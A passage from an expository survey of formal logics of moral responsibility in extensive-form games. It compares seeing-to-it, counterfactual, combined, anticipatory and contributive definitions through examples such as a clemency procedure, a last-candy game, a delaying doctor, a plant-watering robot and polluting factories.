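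Belnap's solution is to let the whole chain of choices count instead of a single one. He calls someone who makes infinitely many real choices in a limited period a "busy chooser". *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) assumes there are no busy choosers, so it can speak of a single choice by which an agent saw to a result.

### The last candy

A game can also be infinite because nobody has to end it. Cui and Naumov imagine newlyweds, Alice and Bob, who have one chocolate left in a box. Each feels uncomfortable about eating it. Alice can eat it or pass the choice to Bob, who can then eat it or pass the choice back, and so on. If Alice eats it at once, the outcome is w1. If she passes and Bob eats it, the outcome is w2. If both pass once and then Alice eats it, the outcome is w3. (These labels are unrelated to those in the clemency tree.) Alice and Bob might also pass forever,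 and then the game never reaches an outcome.

The candy is eaten in every outcome of this game. By the rule for finite trees, "the last candy is eaten" would therefore be guaranteed from the start, so nobody could see to it. Cui and Naumov instead count a result as guaranteed at a point only if both the result holds in every outcome that play can still reach and the part of the tree from that point on is finite. As long as both spouses can keep passing, the candy is not guaranteed to be eaten. Whoever eats it makes this result guaranteed, and so sees to it.

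In another version, a guest will eat the candy after the hundredth pass. The tree is now finite, and the guest, like the perfect device in Jones's brain, guarantees the outcome: the candy is eaten whatever Alice and Bob do. If Alice eats it on her first turn, she does exactly what she did before, but she no longer sees to it that the candy is eaten.

The table also covers responsibility for what Alice does:

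| Outcome | Who sees to it that the candy is eaten | Who sees to it that Alice doesn't see to this | Who is counterfactually responsible for Alice's seeing to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1: Alice eats at once | Alice | nobody | Alice |
| w2: Alice passes, Bob eats | Bob | Bob | nobody |
| w3: both pass, Alice eats | Alice | nobody | Alice and Bob |

In w2 Bob has an excuse for taking the last candy. Before he ate it, Alice might still have eaten it on a later turn. By eating it, he saw to it that she would not be the one who saw to it that the candy was eaten. In w3, unlike in w1, he had the chance to do the same and didn't, so he is counterfactually responsible for her seeing to it that the candy was eaten.

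Bob can't do the reverse and see to it that Alice sees to it that the candy is eaten. If a move of his made that certain, it would also make it certain that the candy is eaten. If his move removed the last alternative, then Alice didn't remove it. If she had already removed it, his move made no difference. Belnap and Perloff prove a similar result for their theory, assuming that agents choose independently. They admit that it conflicts with everyday speech, in which a queen can see to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamonds. They respond that by ordering him to do so, she sees to it that he has an *obligation* to retrieve them, but he still has to decide whether to obey.

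Cui and Naumov's rule has the odd consequence that whoever eats the last candy also sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The rule treats "2 + 2 = 4" like "the last candy is eaten" because both are true in every outcome of the candy game. The requirement that a result not already be certain was supposed to exclude such trivial truths, but it fails when play can go on for ever. One could avoid this by counting endless passing as an outcome in which nobody eats the candy. That would also let us ask who is responsible if the candy is never eaten. We can't ask this in Cui and Naumov's model, because its statements are true or false only at outcomes.

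### Neither notion defines the other

In single-step games, an agent is counterfactually responsible for a result exactly when the result holds and the agent saw to it that the agent did not see to the opposite. Cui and Naumov show that with achievement seeing-to-it this formula fails even in a small finite tree. Suppose, in a two-day version of the doctor's case, that she waits and the patient dies before the second day. She is counterfactually responsible for the death, since she could have treated the patient at once. But she didn't see to it that she would not cure the patient, because after she waited she could still have done so on the second day, and it was nature that removed that possibility.

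For infinite games, Cui and Naumov prove that no other formula works either, and none works in the opposite direction. They use the method that worked for the clemency table.

The candy game is enough to show that counterfactual responsibility can't be defined through seeing-to-it. Conditions built from the statement "Alice eats the candy" using "and", "not" and seeing-to-it pick out only four sets: the outcomes where Alice eats it, those where Bob does, all of them, and none. The outcomes where Bob is counterfactually responsible for Alice's eating it form a different set, which contains w3 and every later outcome where she eats it, but not w1, where he never had a turn.

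The other direction uses a game in which Alice can throw the candy away or pass on her first turn, but not eat it. After that, the spouses take turns as before. Alice is counterfactually responsible for the candy being eaten whenever it is eaten, because she could have thrown it away, and Bob never is, because he can't stop her from eating it later. Conditions built from "the candy is eaten" using counterfactual responsibility again pick out only four sets: the outcomes where the candy is eaten, the one where Alice throws it away, all of them, and none. The outcomes where Alice *sees to* its being eaten are only those where she eats it herself, and they are not one of these four sets.

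Both proofs depend on games that can go on forever. Cui and Naumov left open whether the same results hold for achievement seeing-to-it in finite trees. Shi and Naumov's proof for finite trees doesn't settle this, because it is about their combined definition.

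## Combining lasting power with the deciding move

Strategic seeing-to-it depends on a plan that may stay hidden, and achievement seeing-to-it gives full credit to a doctor who gambled with her patient's life for six days. Shi proposed a definition meant to avoid both problems, and later developed it with Naumov. An agent is responsible for seeing to a result if:

1. at every point on the path of play, the agent had the power to guarantee the result;
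2. the agent made the move that removed the last possibility of the result failing to occur.

In symbols, let *X* be the set of outcomes in which φ holds, and let path(*w*) be the set of points from the start of the tree to the outcome *w*, including both ends. S*ₐ*φ, which stood for deliberative seeing-to-it in single-step games, now stands for the combined notion. It is true in *w* exactly when

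- every point in path(*w*) belongs to win*ₐ*(*X*), and
- path(*w*) contains an achievement point for *X* by *a*.

The second condition also excludes results that were certain from the start.

### A visible power in place of a hidden plan

The first condition concerns the strategies available to the agent, regardless of which one the agent followed. In w1, both the hostile Governor and the willing one meet it for imprisonment, and an observer can check this from the tree and the path.

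The condition is still connected to plans through the rules of backward induction. An agent has the power at every point on the path exactly when its actual moves fit at least one strategy that guarantees the result. If the agent has the power throughout, it could have been following a strategy of making those moves while play stayed on the path and switching to a suitable guaranteeing strategy if someone else left it. The switch is always possible because a point where another agent moves is in win*ₐ*(*X*) only if all the points directly after it are. Conversely, an agent that follows a guaranteeing strategy has the power at every point it passes through. The new condition therefore requires only that the agent's moves be compatible with such a plan, whereas strategic seeing-to-it requires the agent to have one.

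The same rule means that an agent can lose the power only by its own move. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, prove the corresponding fact about the power to avoid a harm, for models that may contain loops. So to check the first condition, we need to know only whether the agent had the power at the start and whether it ever gave it up.

### The clemency verdicts

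| Outcome | Board: counterfactual | Governor: counterfactual | Board: combined | Governor: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: the Board denies, prison | no | no | yes | no |
| w2: the Governor refuses, prison | no | yes | no | yes |
| w3: the Governor grants, release | yes | yes | no | no |

In w1, the Board had the power from the start to keep the prisoner in prison, and its denial settled the matter. The Governor had the same power but made no move. In w2, the Board gave up its power by recommending clemency, while the Governor kept his and used it.

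In w3, the Governor makes the deciding move but at the start lacked the power to guarantee release. Nobody is therefore responsible for seeing to the release, although both agents are counterfactually responsible for it. Likewise, in the procedure that needs ten signatures, the last person to sign no longer gets sole credit, and all ten are counterfactually responsible because any of them could have refused.

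These verdicts match those of strategic seeing-to-it except for the hostile Governor in w1. Neither form of responsibility implies the other, because the Board has only the combined form in w1 and both agents have only the counterfactual form in w3.

Logicians do not agree on the first condition. Mohsen and Naumov cite Shi's paper for responsibility for "seeing to harm", but they define it by the last alternative alone. In their example, three factories take turns dumping one load of pollutant each, and each can reach two of three lakes. The fish die in any lake that receives two loads. The first factory uses Lake A and the second uses Lake C. The third can reach only A and C, so it must kill the fish in one of them. Mohsen and Naumov hold the second factory responsible for seeing to the harm.

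The combined definition gives the same verdict here. If the first factory had used Lake B, the second could have used B too, so the second factory had the power from the beginning to guarantee some deaths. The definitions differ in a case like w3, where the Governor makes the deciding move but lacked the power at the start. If the prisoner's release were a harm, the Governor would be responsible for seeing to it under the simpler definition but not the combined one.

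### Jones and Black

When Jones kills Smith on his own, he is responsible for seeing to Smith's death. He could guarantee the death from the start, and by killing Smith he removed the only outcome in which Smith survives. Black is not responsible, because he made no move. If Jones starts to decide against the killing and Black makes him kill Smith, only Black is responsible, because Jones gave up his power to guarantee the death when he made his first move.

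This agrees with Frankfurt's view that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he could not have avoided it. Under the counterfactual definition, nobody is responsible for the death when Jones acts alone.

But the agreement depends on Black's freedom to leave Jones alone, which Frankfurt considered irrelevant. If a perfect machine takes Black's place, there is no possible outcome in which Smith lives for Jones to rule out, so under the definition he is not responsible for seeing to the death. The definition doesn't require that Jones himself could have prevented the death, but it keeps the weaker requirement that some combination of moves would have let Smith live. Frankfurt's argument counts against both requirements, because an unused backup has no more influence on Jones when it is perfect than when it might fail.

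With the perfect machine, Jones is still responsible for seeing to the narrower fact that he killed Smith on his own.

The verdict also depends on who makes the first move. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a reply to Frankfurt in which the sign that would trigger the intervention is something Jones does and could have avoided. Suppose the sign determines what Jones does. If he can choose whether to give it, he sees to Smith's death by withholding it. If the sign is a twitch he doesn't control, Nature makes the first move and removes the last alternative, so Jones is not responsible. The definition gives a verdict for each tree, but whoever draws the tree has to decide whether a twitch counts as a choice.

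### The doctor's delay

In the doctor's game with Nature, where a seventh day without treatment is always fatal, the verdicts on the doctor are:

| What happens | Counterfactually responsible for the result | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| She treats the patient on day one, and the patient is cured | yes | yes |
| She waits six days and treats on the seventh, and the patient is cured | yes | no |
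| She waits, and the patient dies on day three | yes | no |
| She never treats, and the patient dies on day seven | yes | yes |

The counterfactual column is the same throughout because the doctor could guarantee either result at the start, by treating the patient at once or by never treating her.

Shi and Naumov conclude that the doctor who treats late is not responsible for seeing to the cure, because she gave up her power on day one. The same conclusion applies to a doctor who waits only one day and treats on the second.

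The combined notion gives less satisfactory results for the two deaths. By waiting, the doctor keeps the power to guarantee the patient's death, since she can go on withholding treatment until the seventh day. If the patient survives until then, the doctor's final refusal removes the last chance of a cure, and she is responsible for seeing to the death. If the patient dies on day three, Nature makes the deciding move and the doctor is not responsible in this sense, although she has behaved in exactly the same way up to that point. Her counterfactual responsibility is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to use it alongside the combined notion.

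In a variant of the example, the patient cannot die before day seven. Nature then has no move on the first six days, and the doctor keeps the power to guarantee a cure until she uses it. If she waits six days and then treats the patient, she is as responsible for seeing to the cure as if she had acted at once. Under this definition, delay therefore removes an agent's responsibility only when it puts the result outside her power.

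That seems right for the cure. If the patient spends the six days in pain, the pain is a separate result, which the doctor could have prevented by treating her on the first day.

### Why one notion cannot replace the other

The single-step formula for counterfactual responsibility, "φ and S*ₐ* not S*ₐ* not φ", fails with the combined notion even in the Montana tree. The Governor is counterfactually responsible for imprisonment in w2, but the formula is false there. He doesn't see to the prisoner's release in any outcome, so it is certain that he doesn't see to the release, and nobody is responsible for seeing to something certain.

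Shi and Naumov prove that no other formula works either, and that none works in the opposite direction. They use the same truth-set method that worked for the clemency table.

Their first proof uses a tree with three agents and four outcomes. We can picture it as a manager who chooses whether to give an application to Ann or Ben. The person who receives it then approves or rejects it. At the start, nobody can guarantee approval or rejection, because the manager doesn't make the final decision and neither Ann nor Ben can be sure of getting the application. So nobody is responsible for seeing to either result in any outcome.

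Formulas built from "the application is approved" using "and", "not" and the combined notion can pick out only four sets of outcomes: the two approvals, the two rejections, all the outcomes, and none. Applying the combined notion to any of these sets gives the empty set, which is already one of the four. But Ann is counterfactually responsible for approval only in the outcome where she approves the application herself. The set containing just that outcome is not among the four, so no such formula can express her counterfactual responsibility.

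The other direction takes more work. Shi and Naumov's game is in effect a finite version of the game in which Alice first throws away the last candy or passes, and the spouses then take turns to eat it or pass. It is as if the candy spoils after a fixed number of turns, so it can also go uneaten at the end.

If Bob eats the candy on his first turn, he makes the deciding move, so Alice is not responsible for seeing to it that the candy is eaten. If he passes and Alice eats it, she makes the deciding move and is responsible. In both cases she had the power to ensure this result from the beginning, because she could pass once and then eat the candy if Bob didn't. A formula for Alice's responsibility must therefore distinguish the outcome in which Bob eats the candy from the one in which she does.

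Counterfactual responsibility can distinguish the outcomes where someone eats the candy only by working backward from the end of the game. Alice could have thrown the candy away, so she is counterfactually responsible in all of these outcomes, which doesn't help tell them apart. The only other person who can guarantee that nobody eats the candy is whoever has the last turn, who can let it spoil. One use of the operator can therefore single out the last such outcome, a second use can single out the one before it, and so on.

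For any formula, we can make the game so long that the formula cannot reach the first two of these outcomes. The formula then has the same truth value for both, although the combined notion holds for only one of them. Shi and Naumov need a longer game for each longer formula, whereas Cui and Naumov's proof for achievement seeing-to-it uses a single infinite game.

### Responsibility for being responsible

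Repeating "agent *a* is responsible for seeing to it that" can change a statement's meaning, so S*ₐ*S*ₐ*φ is not equivalent to S*ₐ*φ. In w2, the Governor is responsible for seeing to it that the prisoner stays in prison, but not for seeing to it that he is responsible for this. At the start, he could guarantee that the prisoner would stay in prison, but not that he would be the one to settle it, because the Board might deny clemency first.

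The Board in w1, by contrast, could guarantee from the start that it would deny clemency, so it sees to its own responsibility as well as to the imprisonment. The repeated operator thus describes a real power to secure both a result and one's own part in bringing it about.

Shi and Naumov call the lack of equivalence perhaps one of the most unexpected properties of their notion. The deliberative and achievement versions don't change when repeated for the same agent, and neither does counterfactual responsibility. An agent that could have prevented a result could have used the same strategy to prevent its own responsibility for that result.

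### How long it takes to compute a verdict

Shi gives an algorithm that finds all the outcomes in which a formula is true. Its running time is at most proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of points in the tree. The algorithm evaluates the innermost parts of the formula first. For each use of the combined notion, it works backwards through the tree to find where the agent can guarantee the result and which moves are deciding. It then searches forwards from the start and abandons a branch as soon as the agent can no longer guarantee the result or someone else has made the deciding move.

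Each of these passes is efficient, taking time proportional to the size of the tree. But the tree can grow very quickly. If twenty committee members vote yes or no in turn, the full tree of their votes has more than a million outcomes. For a real institution, writing out the tree may be harder than running the method on it.

### The Governor who still goes free

In w1, the hostile Governor is not responsible for seeing to the imprisonment he wanted. Shi and Naumov accept this result because he took no action. Shi had earlier objected that judging agents purely by their plans amounts to accusing them of "thoughtcrime".

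This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks that a settled intention matters even before the agent acts on it. A better reply is that the hostile and willing Governors have the same tree and the same path. Under any definition that uses only these, whatever its conditions on power and moves, either both Governors are responsible or neither is. If the hostile Governor were responsible in w1, the willing one would also be responsible for the imprisonment of a man he would have freed. That looks like a worse mistake than clearing the hostile Governor.

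The definition gives officials a reason to let others go first. Suppose the Governor could also refuse clemency before the Board met. If he did, he would be responsible for seeing to the imprisonment. If he waited and the Board denied clemency, he would have neither kind of responsibility for it. Others could now see that he chose to wait, but a Governor who was willing to grant clemency and wanted to hear the Board's opinion first would also wait.

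### Losing power for a single move

An agent that gives up its power even briefly loses all credit for seeing to the result. Because the branches carry no probabilities, the doctor loses all credit even if the delay creates only a tiny risk. The same rule can excuse an agent who does harm. Suppose Jones gives Smith a one-in-a-million chance to escape. Smith fails, and Jones kills him while Black stands by, ready to step in if Jones holds back.

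Jones is no longer responsible for seeing to the death, because for a moment Smith could have got away whatever Jones did. Jones isn't counterfactually responsible either, because he could never guarantee that Black would leave Smith alive. Only Nature could have guaranteed Smith's survival, by letting him escape. So a killer who would have been responsible if he had acted at once avoids responsibility by first giving his victim an almost worthless chance to escape.

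Shi and Naumov's theorem about trees with two agents provides a partial reply. If at some earlier point the agent who makes the deciding move could not guarantee the result, then the other agent could have guaranteed the opposite at that point, and so is counterfactually responsible. In w3, for example, the other agent is the Board. The theorem explains why the agent who makes the deciding move gets no credit for securing the result alone. It is less helpful when the other agent is Nature, as in the doctor's case, and it does not extend to trees with more than two agents.

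The definition gives a more general reply if we describe the result more narrowly. The late doctor is responsible for seeing to it that the patient does not die on day seven, though not for seeing to the cure. She had the power to guarantee this throughout, and her treatment removed the last possibility that the patient would die that day. She gets credit for what she did on the last day but not for the patient's luck on the first six. Likewise, Jones is responsible for seeing to it that Smith either escapes or dies. He had the power to guarantee this from the start, and it was not settled until he killed Smith.

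The narrower description also helps when an agent lacked the power at the start through no fault of its own. Shi and Naumov add an opening move in which Montana's legislature decides whether to let the Governor grant clemency without the Board's support. If the legislature keeps the old procedure and the Board denies clemency, the Board is no longer responsible for seeing to the imprisonment, because the legislature could have removed its power to block clemency. But the Board acts just as it did in the smaller tree, and it is still responsible for seeing to it that the prisoner does not go free *under the old procedure*.

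This reply has the same weakness as the claim that Jones is responsible only for killing Smith *on his own*. It identifies what the agent controlled, but people usually want to know who is responsible for the imprisonment or the death itself. The narrower description seems enough for the doctor, since the complaint against her is about the six days of danger. Gladyshev and colleagues' notion of failing to minimize a risk could cover that complaint even though the patient lived. The narrower description is not enough for Jones, because he killed Smith deliberately and the chance he offered first does little to excuse him.

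## Judging plans, judging histories and looking ahead

The combined definition applies to a path of play that has already ended, but an agent that still has to choose needs a way to compare plans. De Giacomo and colleagues developed one using their example of a plant-watering robot, and a later version appeared in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025). In the morning and again in the afternoon, the robot decides whether to water the plant, and then it either rains or stays dry. By the afternoon the robot knows whether it rained in the morning, so it can skip the morning watering and wait to see whether it rains.

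### Statements about a whole day

The results in this model are statements in linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is a record of what happened at each step, and here it covers one day with two steps. Besides "and" and "not", the language has operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". "Eventually the plant gets water" is true of any day on which it rains or the robot waters the plant. "The plant gets water exactly once" takes a slightly longer formula.

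We could instead list the days on which such a statement is true, as we did with the outcomes of the clemency tree. But as we add steps, the list grows as fast as the tree of committee votes.

The model treats everything the robot doesn't control as a single opponent, the environment. An environment strategy specifies the weather that follows each thing the robot might do. A second formula describes the environment, for example "it may rain at any time" or "it is certain to rain", and rules out the strategies that don't fit. If rain is certain, the robot isn't actively responsible for the plant getting water, even if it waters the plant itself.

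### Three tests for the robot

Let σ be the robot's strategy, *e* an environment strategy, and play(σ, *e*) the day they produce together. For an unwanted result φ, there are three tests:

- **Against a known strategy.** φ holds in play(σ, *e*), and the robot had another strategy σ′ such that φ fails in play(σ′, *e*). This is ordinary passive responsibility, with the environment's whole strategy held fixed.
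- **On a history alone.** Some environment strategy that fits the recorded day would make the robot responsible by the first test.
- **Inexcusable.** The robot is responsible by one of these tests, and σ′ is also at least as good as σ at avoiding φ against *every* possible environment strategy.

In the third case, not knowing what the weather would do doesn't excuse the robot, because σ′ would have been at least as good in any weather. The 2025 version calls this kind "strong" and the ordinary kind "weak".

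One robot never waters its plant. A second robot waits, doing nothing in the morning and watering in the afternoon only if the morning was dry. Suppose first that the unwanted result is a day without any water. This can't happen to the waiting robot's plant. If it happens to the first robot's plant, the first robot is responsible by all three tests, because watering in the morning would have prevented it in any weather.

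The verdicts vary more if the plant needs water exactly once. Rain and watering in the same half of the day count as two. In the table, the known strategy is one where the weather would have been the same whatever the robot did. The table also includes a third robot, which waters twice, for comparison.

| Robot | What happened | Passive, known strategy | Passive, history alone | Inexcusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
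| Waits | Dry morning, robot waters, wet afternoon | yes | yes | no |
| Waits | Rain in both halves | no | yes | no |
| Never waters | Dry all day | yes | yes | no |
| Never waters | Rain in both halves | no | yes | no |
| Waters twice | Dry all day | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, the waiting robot would have done better by leaving the plant alone. But if the afternoon had stayed dry, leaving it alone would have been a mistake, so the robot has an excuse. The robot that never waters also has an excuse, since a single shower would have made its plan right. The robot that waters twice has no excuse because its plan fails in every kind of weather.

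The verdicts on days with two showers look wrong, because if it was going to rain in both halves anyway, the plant would have had too much water under any plan. But the record also fits a strange environment strategy under which the day would have been dry if the robot had watered in the morning, and one such strategy is enough for the second test. A better description of the weather can't exclude this strategy, because an LTLf formula describes one day at a time and "the rain doesn't depend on the robot" is a comparison between days.

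The test makes more sense when the environment is a person who might respond. De Giacomo and colleagues leave settings with several agents for later work, but suggest that each agent would treat the others as part of its environment. The Governor would then be the environment for Montana's Board. When the Board denies clemency, in w1, the history is consistent with a Governor who would have granted it. The Board is therefore passively responsible for the imprisonment, judged on the history alone, and it has no excuse, since recommending clemency could only have helped. The Governor is not responsible, because no plan of his would have freed the prisoner once the Board was going to deny clemency.

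We could require responsibility under every environment strategy that fits the record instead of under just one. This would remove the odd verdicts about rain, but it would also clear the Board of responsibility in w1, because a hostile Governor fits the record too.

### Asking before acting

Attribution means assigning responsibility after the event. *Anticipation* means working out, before the agent acts, what responsibility a plan could bring. An agent anticipates responsibility for φ if it would be responsible for φ against at least one possible environment strategy.

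De Giacomo and colleagues connect this to two kinds of plan that computer scientists already study. A plan is *dominant* if it succeeds in every case in which any plan would succeed. It is *best-effort* if no other plan is at least as good in every case and better in some. They prove that an agent anticipates passive responsibility for φ exactly when its plan is not dominant for avoiding φ, and inexcusable responsibility exactly when its plan is not best-effort.

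Dominant plans are rare, so an agent often can't avoid the risk of passive responsibility. But a best-effort plan always exists, and if there is a dominant plan, every best-effort plan is dominant. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that an agent choosing a plan need only consider inexcusable passive responsibility.

Best-effort plans can also be described step by step. Whenever the agent can guarantee success, the plan does so. When success is possible but can't be guaranteed, the plan keeps it possible. The doctor who waits six days breaks the first rule because she could have guaranteed a cure on day one, so she is inexcusably responsible if the patient dies on day three.

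This verdict depends on the treatment always working. If it fails once in a thousand times, nobody can guarantee a cure on any day, and waiting keeps a cure possible. The doctor can then argue that her plan would have done better than treating at once if the treatment had failed on day one but worked on day seven. Under the definition, this counts as an excuse however unlikely it is. An agent that avoids only inexcusable responsibility could therefore wait while the patient's chances get worse.

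Anticipation does distinguish the two Governors, although the difference doesn't show in w1. A Governor can see it by examining his own plan before the Board acts. The hostile Governor's plan could lead to w2, where he would be inexcusably responsible for the imprisonment. The willing Governor's plan carries no such risk.

### Contributing to a result

Parker and colleagues studied anticipation earlier, in a model where several agents act at once at each step. The agents' plans are fixed lists of actions, so no agent can wait and react to what another does.

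They add a third notion, *contributive responsibility*, which applies Braham and van Hees' test to these plans. An agent contributes to a result if some group's actions guaranteed the result and would not have done so without that agent's actions. Any two of the three men who pushed the car off the cliff form such a group, so all three contribute. In the example of the sealed clemency letters, the Board and the Governor both contribute to the imprisonment if both oppose release. If they disagree, only the one who opposes release contributes.

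If an avoidable result happened, at least one agent contributed to it. To prove this, Parker and colleagues first hold everyone's actions fixed, which guarantees the result, and then release the agents one at a time. Once all of them are free to act differently, the result is no longer guaranteed, so the guarantee must have disappeared when some particular agent was released, and that agent contributed to the result.

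Before anyone acts, the contributive and passive notions are equivalent. Suppose an agent might contribute to a result as part of some group. The rest of the group can't guarantee the result without the agent's action, so the agent and everyone outside the group could make choices that would avoid it. If those outside the group make such choices but the agent keeps to its plan, the result occurs, and the agent could have prevented it by changing only its own action. The agent therefore also risks passive responsibility.

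Parker and colleagues use this to show how agents could coordinate without communicating. If every agent follows a plan that carries no risk of passive responsibility for missing a shared goal, they will achieve the goal whenever it is achievable. If they missed it, some agent would have contributed to the failure, so that agent's plan would have carried the risk. When an agent can guarantee the goal alone, its plans without this risk are exactly the ones that guarantee it.

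An example with two self-driving cars shows how much depends on the choice of goal. The cars approach a junction, and each can move or stay put at each of two steps. If both move at once, they collide, and each is passively responsible because it could have waited one step. If both stay put throughout, there is no collision, but the first car is actively responsible for not having crossed. Never moving is a perfect plan for a car whose only goal is to avoid collisions.

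The coordination result doesn't apply if the goal is for both cars to cross safely within the two steps, because every plan then carries some risk of passive responsibility. Whichever step one car picks, the other car might pick the same one, in which case the first car should have picked the other step. Letting the cars watch each other wouldn't solve this by itself, because each might wait for the other to go.

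### More than one goal

The junction already involves two goals, safety and crossing. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends the theory to agents with several goals, some of which may matter more than others. Its example is Anna, a robot with five jobs in a shopping centre, including watering the plants and emptying the bins. A customer called Ben can get in her way.

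Suppose Anna had time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both, and she did neither. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for the two failures together. Parker and colleagues therefore require an accuser to name one alternative strategy and count everything that would have been different under it, including anything Anna achieved that she would not have achieved otherwise.

Anna can answer with an excuse, which is some way Ben might have behaved that would have made her strategy better than the accuser's. Parker and colleagues also considered a stricter rule, under which an excuse counts only if her strategy would have won by at least as much as it lost this time. They rejected it because, with three strategies and three ways for Ben to behave, it can imply that Anna should have preferred the first strategy to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

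They then prove three results about planning:

- A plan minimises anticipated passive responsibility exactly when it minimises worst-case *regret*, which is how far the outcome falls short of the best one available given what the others did.
- A plan minimises anticipated inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other plan dominates it.
- Some plan always does both.

These results make responsibility look more like a new description of two old aims for a planning agent than a new aim. They also carry over a known weakness of regret, which is that a plan with the smallest worst-case regret may do badly in all the likely cases. Parker and colleagues note that their model contains no information about which cases are likely.

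### How hard the questions are

Parker and colleagues show that, for fixed plans, deciding whether an agent is passively responsible, or could become so, is NP-complete. A proposed alternative plan is quick to check, but no quick method is known for finding one.

Strategies that react to events make the problem harder. In the 2025 version, deciding active or passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula for the result, so the memory needed grows only moderately, though the time may grow much faster. For the inexcusable kind, the time can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about four billion steps for *n* = 5 and 18 quintillion for *n* = 6. An algorithm can find a case of passive responsibility by searching for one course of events that turns out badly and one alternative that would have gone better, but to rule out an excuse it has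 to check whether the agent could still guarantee success at each point the agent's plan might reach.

Checking any of the three notions takes time doubly exponential in the length of the environment's description, but only polynomial in the size of the agent's strategy and the length of the recorded history. Shi's algorithm for the combined definition is much faster relative to the size of its input, but that input is the whole tree, which a short formula can describe.

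For inexcusable responsibility on a finished history, the theorem behind the algorithm conflicts with the definition, which is the safer guide. The definition compares strategies against every possible environment, while the theorem compares them only against environments that fit the record. The agent's actual strategy fails in all of those, because it reproduces the recorded history. Any strategy that might have succeeded then counts as better, so the agent has no excuse. Under the theorem, the robot that never waters would be inexcusably responsible on a dry day for failing to give the plant exactly one watering, although it is excused under the definition. Ordinary and inexcusable responsibility would also coincide on finished histories, so they would be equally difficult to check, contrary to the complexity results.

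### Would such an agent learn to wait?

Suppose again that the Governor can refuse clemency before the Board meets. He wants the prisoner to stay in prison, but he also wants to avoid responsibility for it. He can refuse at once, or he can wait and refuse only if the Board recommends clemency. The prisoner stays in prison either way, but the definitions treat the two plans differently:

| Is the Governor responsible for the imprisonment? | He refuses early | He waits, the Board denies | He waits, the Board recommends, he refuses |
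|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | no | no | yes |
| Passive or inexcusable, on the history | yes | no | yes |
| Achievement or combined seeing-to-it | yes | no | yes |
| Strategic seeing-to-it | yes | yes | yes |
| Contributive, applied to whole strategies | yes | yes | yes |

Under counterfactual responsibility, the Governor does better by refusing early, just as the Governor who left a binding instruction and went away did better. Under the definitions in the next two rows, the Governor does better by waiting. If the Board denies nine applications in ten, a Governor who always refuses early is responsible every time, while one who waits is responsible only one time in ten. An agent that learned by trial and error and was penalized whenever it was responsible would have a reason to let the Board go first.

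A planner that minimises *anticipated* passive responsibility has no such reason. It has to consider that the Board might recommend clemency, so waiting in order to refuse is no better than refusing early. The only plan without risk is to wait and then grant clemency. The planner still waits, but to keep the prisoner's release possible.

The last two rows don't reward waiting because they count the Governor's plan even when he never uses it. Mu and Najib (2026) also assess whole strategies in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, but they divide responsibility into shares. They fix the agents' strategies one at a time and, at each step, find the lowest chance of the bad result that the agents not yet fixed could achieve. An agent's share depends on how much fixing its strategy raises that chance, averaged over the possible orders.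 They then look for combinations of strategies that are stable when each agent weighs its expected reward against its share.

If the Board denies clemency, fixing the hostile Governor's plan first raises that chance from 0 to 1. Fixing it after the Board's denial adds nothing, so his share is one half. His share is also one half if he refuses early and the Board would have denied clemency. If the Board would have recommended clemency, he bears all the responsibility whether he refuses early or late. Waiting therefore doesn't reduce his share. A Governor willing to grant clemency has a share of zero. But to calculate these shares, Mu and Najib need to know how the Governor would have responded to a recommendation he never received.

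## Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

When an official escapes responsibility by waiting, somebody else may still be responsible for the result, or nobody may be. A *responsibility gap* for a result is the set of outcomes in which the result holds, it was not certain from the start, and no single agent is responsible for it. Which outcomes belong to the gap depends on the definition of responsibility. In w1, where Montana's Board denies clemency, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment, but the Board is responsible for seeing to it under the combined definition. Shi and Naumov therefore define one gap for each kind of responsibility, and another for outcomes in which nobody has either kind.

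*Diffusion* of responsibility occurs when two or more agents are responsible for the same result. For example, the Board and the Governor are both counterfactually responsible when the prisoner goes free in w3. Jiang and Naumov consider diffusion undesirable because each agent can blame the other afterwards. Each can also leave it to the other to prevent a harm, as bystanders do in an emergency.

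The responsibility gaps in this section come from how a procedure divides power among agents who are all capable of bearing responsibility. Writers on the ethics of AI often use "responsibility gap" for a different problem, in which a machine causes harm but cannot bear responsibility.

### Two factories on a river

In their paper on higher-order responsibility, Jiang and Naumov adapt Halpern's pollution example. Factories A and B each hold 20 kilograms of pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish in the river. The fish survive only if both factories refrain from dumping, just as the prisoner goes free only if both the Board and the Governor support him. The fish die in three cases:

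| What the factories do | Counterfactually responsible if they act at once | Counterfactually responsible if B sees A's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Both dump | nobody | nobody |
| Only A dumps | nobody | nobody |
| Only B dumps | nobody | B |

If the factories act at once, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump, so all three cases are in the gap. Suppose instead that A chooses first and B sees what A has done. If A refrains, B can guarantee that the fish survive by refraining too, so B is counterfactually responsible if it dumps. If A dumps, the fish will die whatever B does, so the two cases in which A dumps remain in the gap.

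When only B dumps, its action and the effect are the same in both settings. Moving second makes B responsible because B then knows that the fish will live unless it kills them. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic law also uses order to assign responsibility. A "give way" sign determines which driver must decide after seeing the other, so that a particular driver is responsible if they collide.

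Mohsen and Naumov likewise call acting simultaneously "probably the worst option" for individual responsibility in their example of three factories and three lakes. The fish die in any lake that receives two loads of pollutant. If the factories act simultaneously, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive. If they act in turn, the last factory is responsible whenever it has a harmless lake to use and chooses the other. But if the earlier factories have used both lakes it can reach, either choice kills fish, and nobody is counterfactually responsible.

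### Who should dress last

In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles form a salsa team. At a competition's opening ceremony, each team must present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each of the three has a red, a white and a blue costume, but they forget to coordinate. Ann wears red, Bob white and Charles blue, and the organisers disqualify them. If they dressed independently, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is counterfactually responsible.

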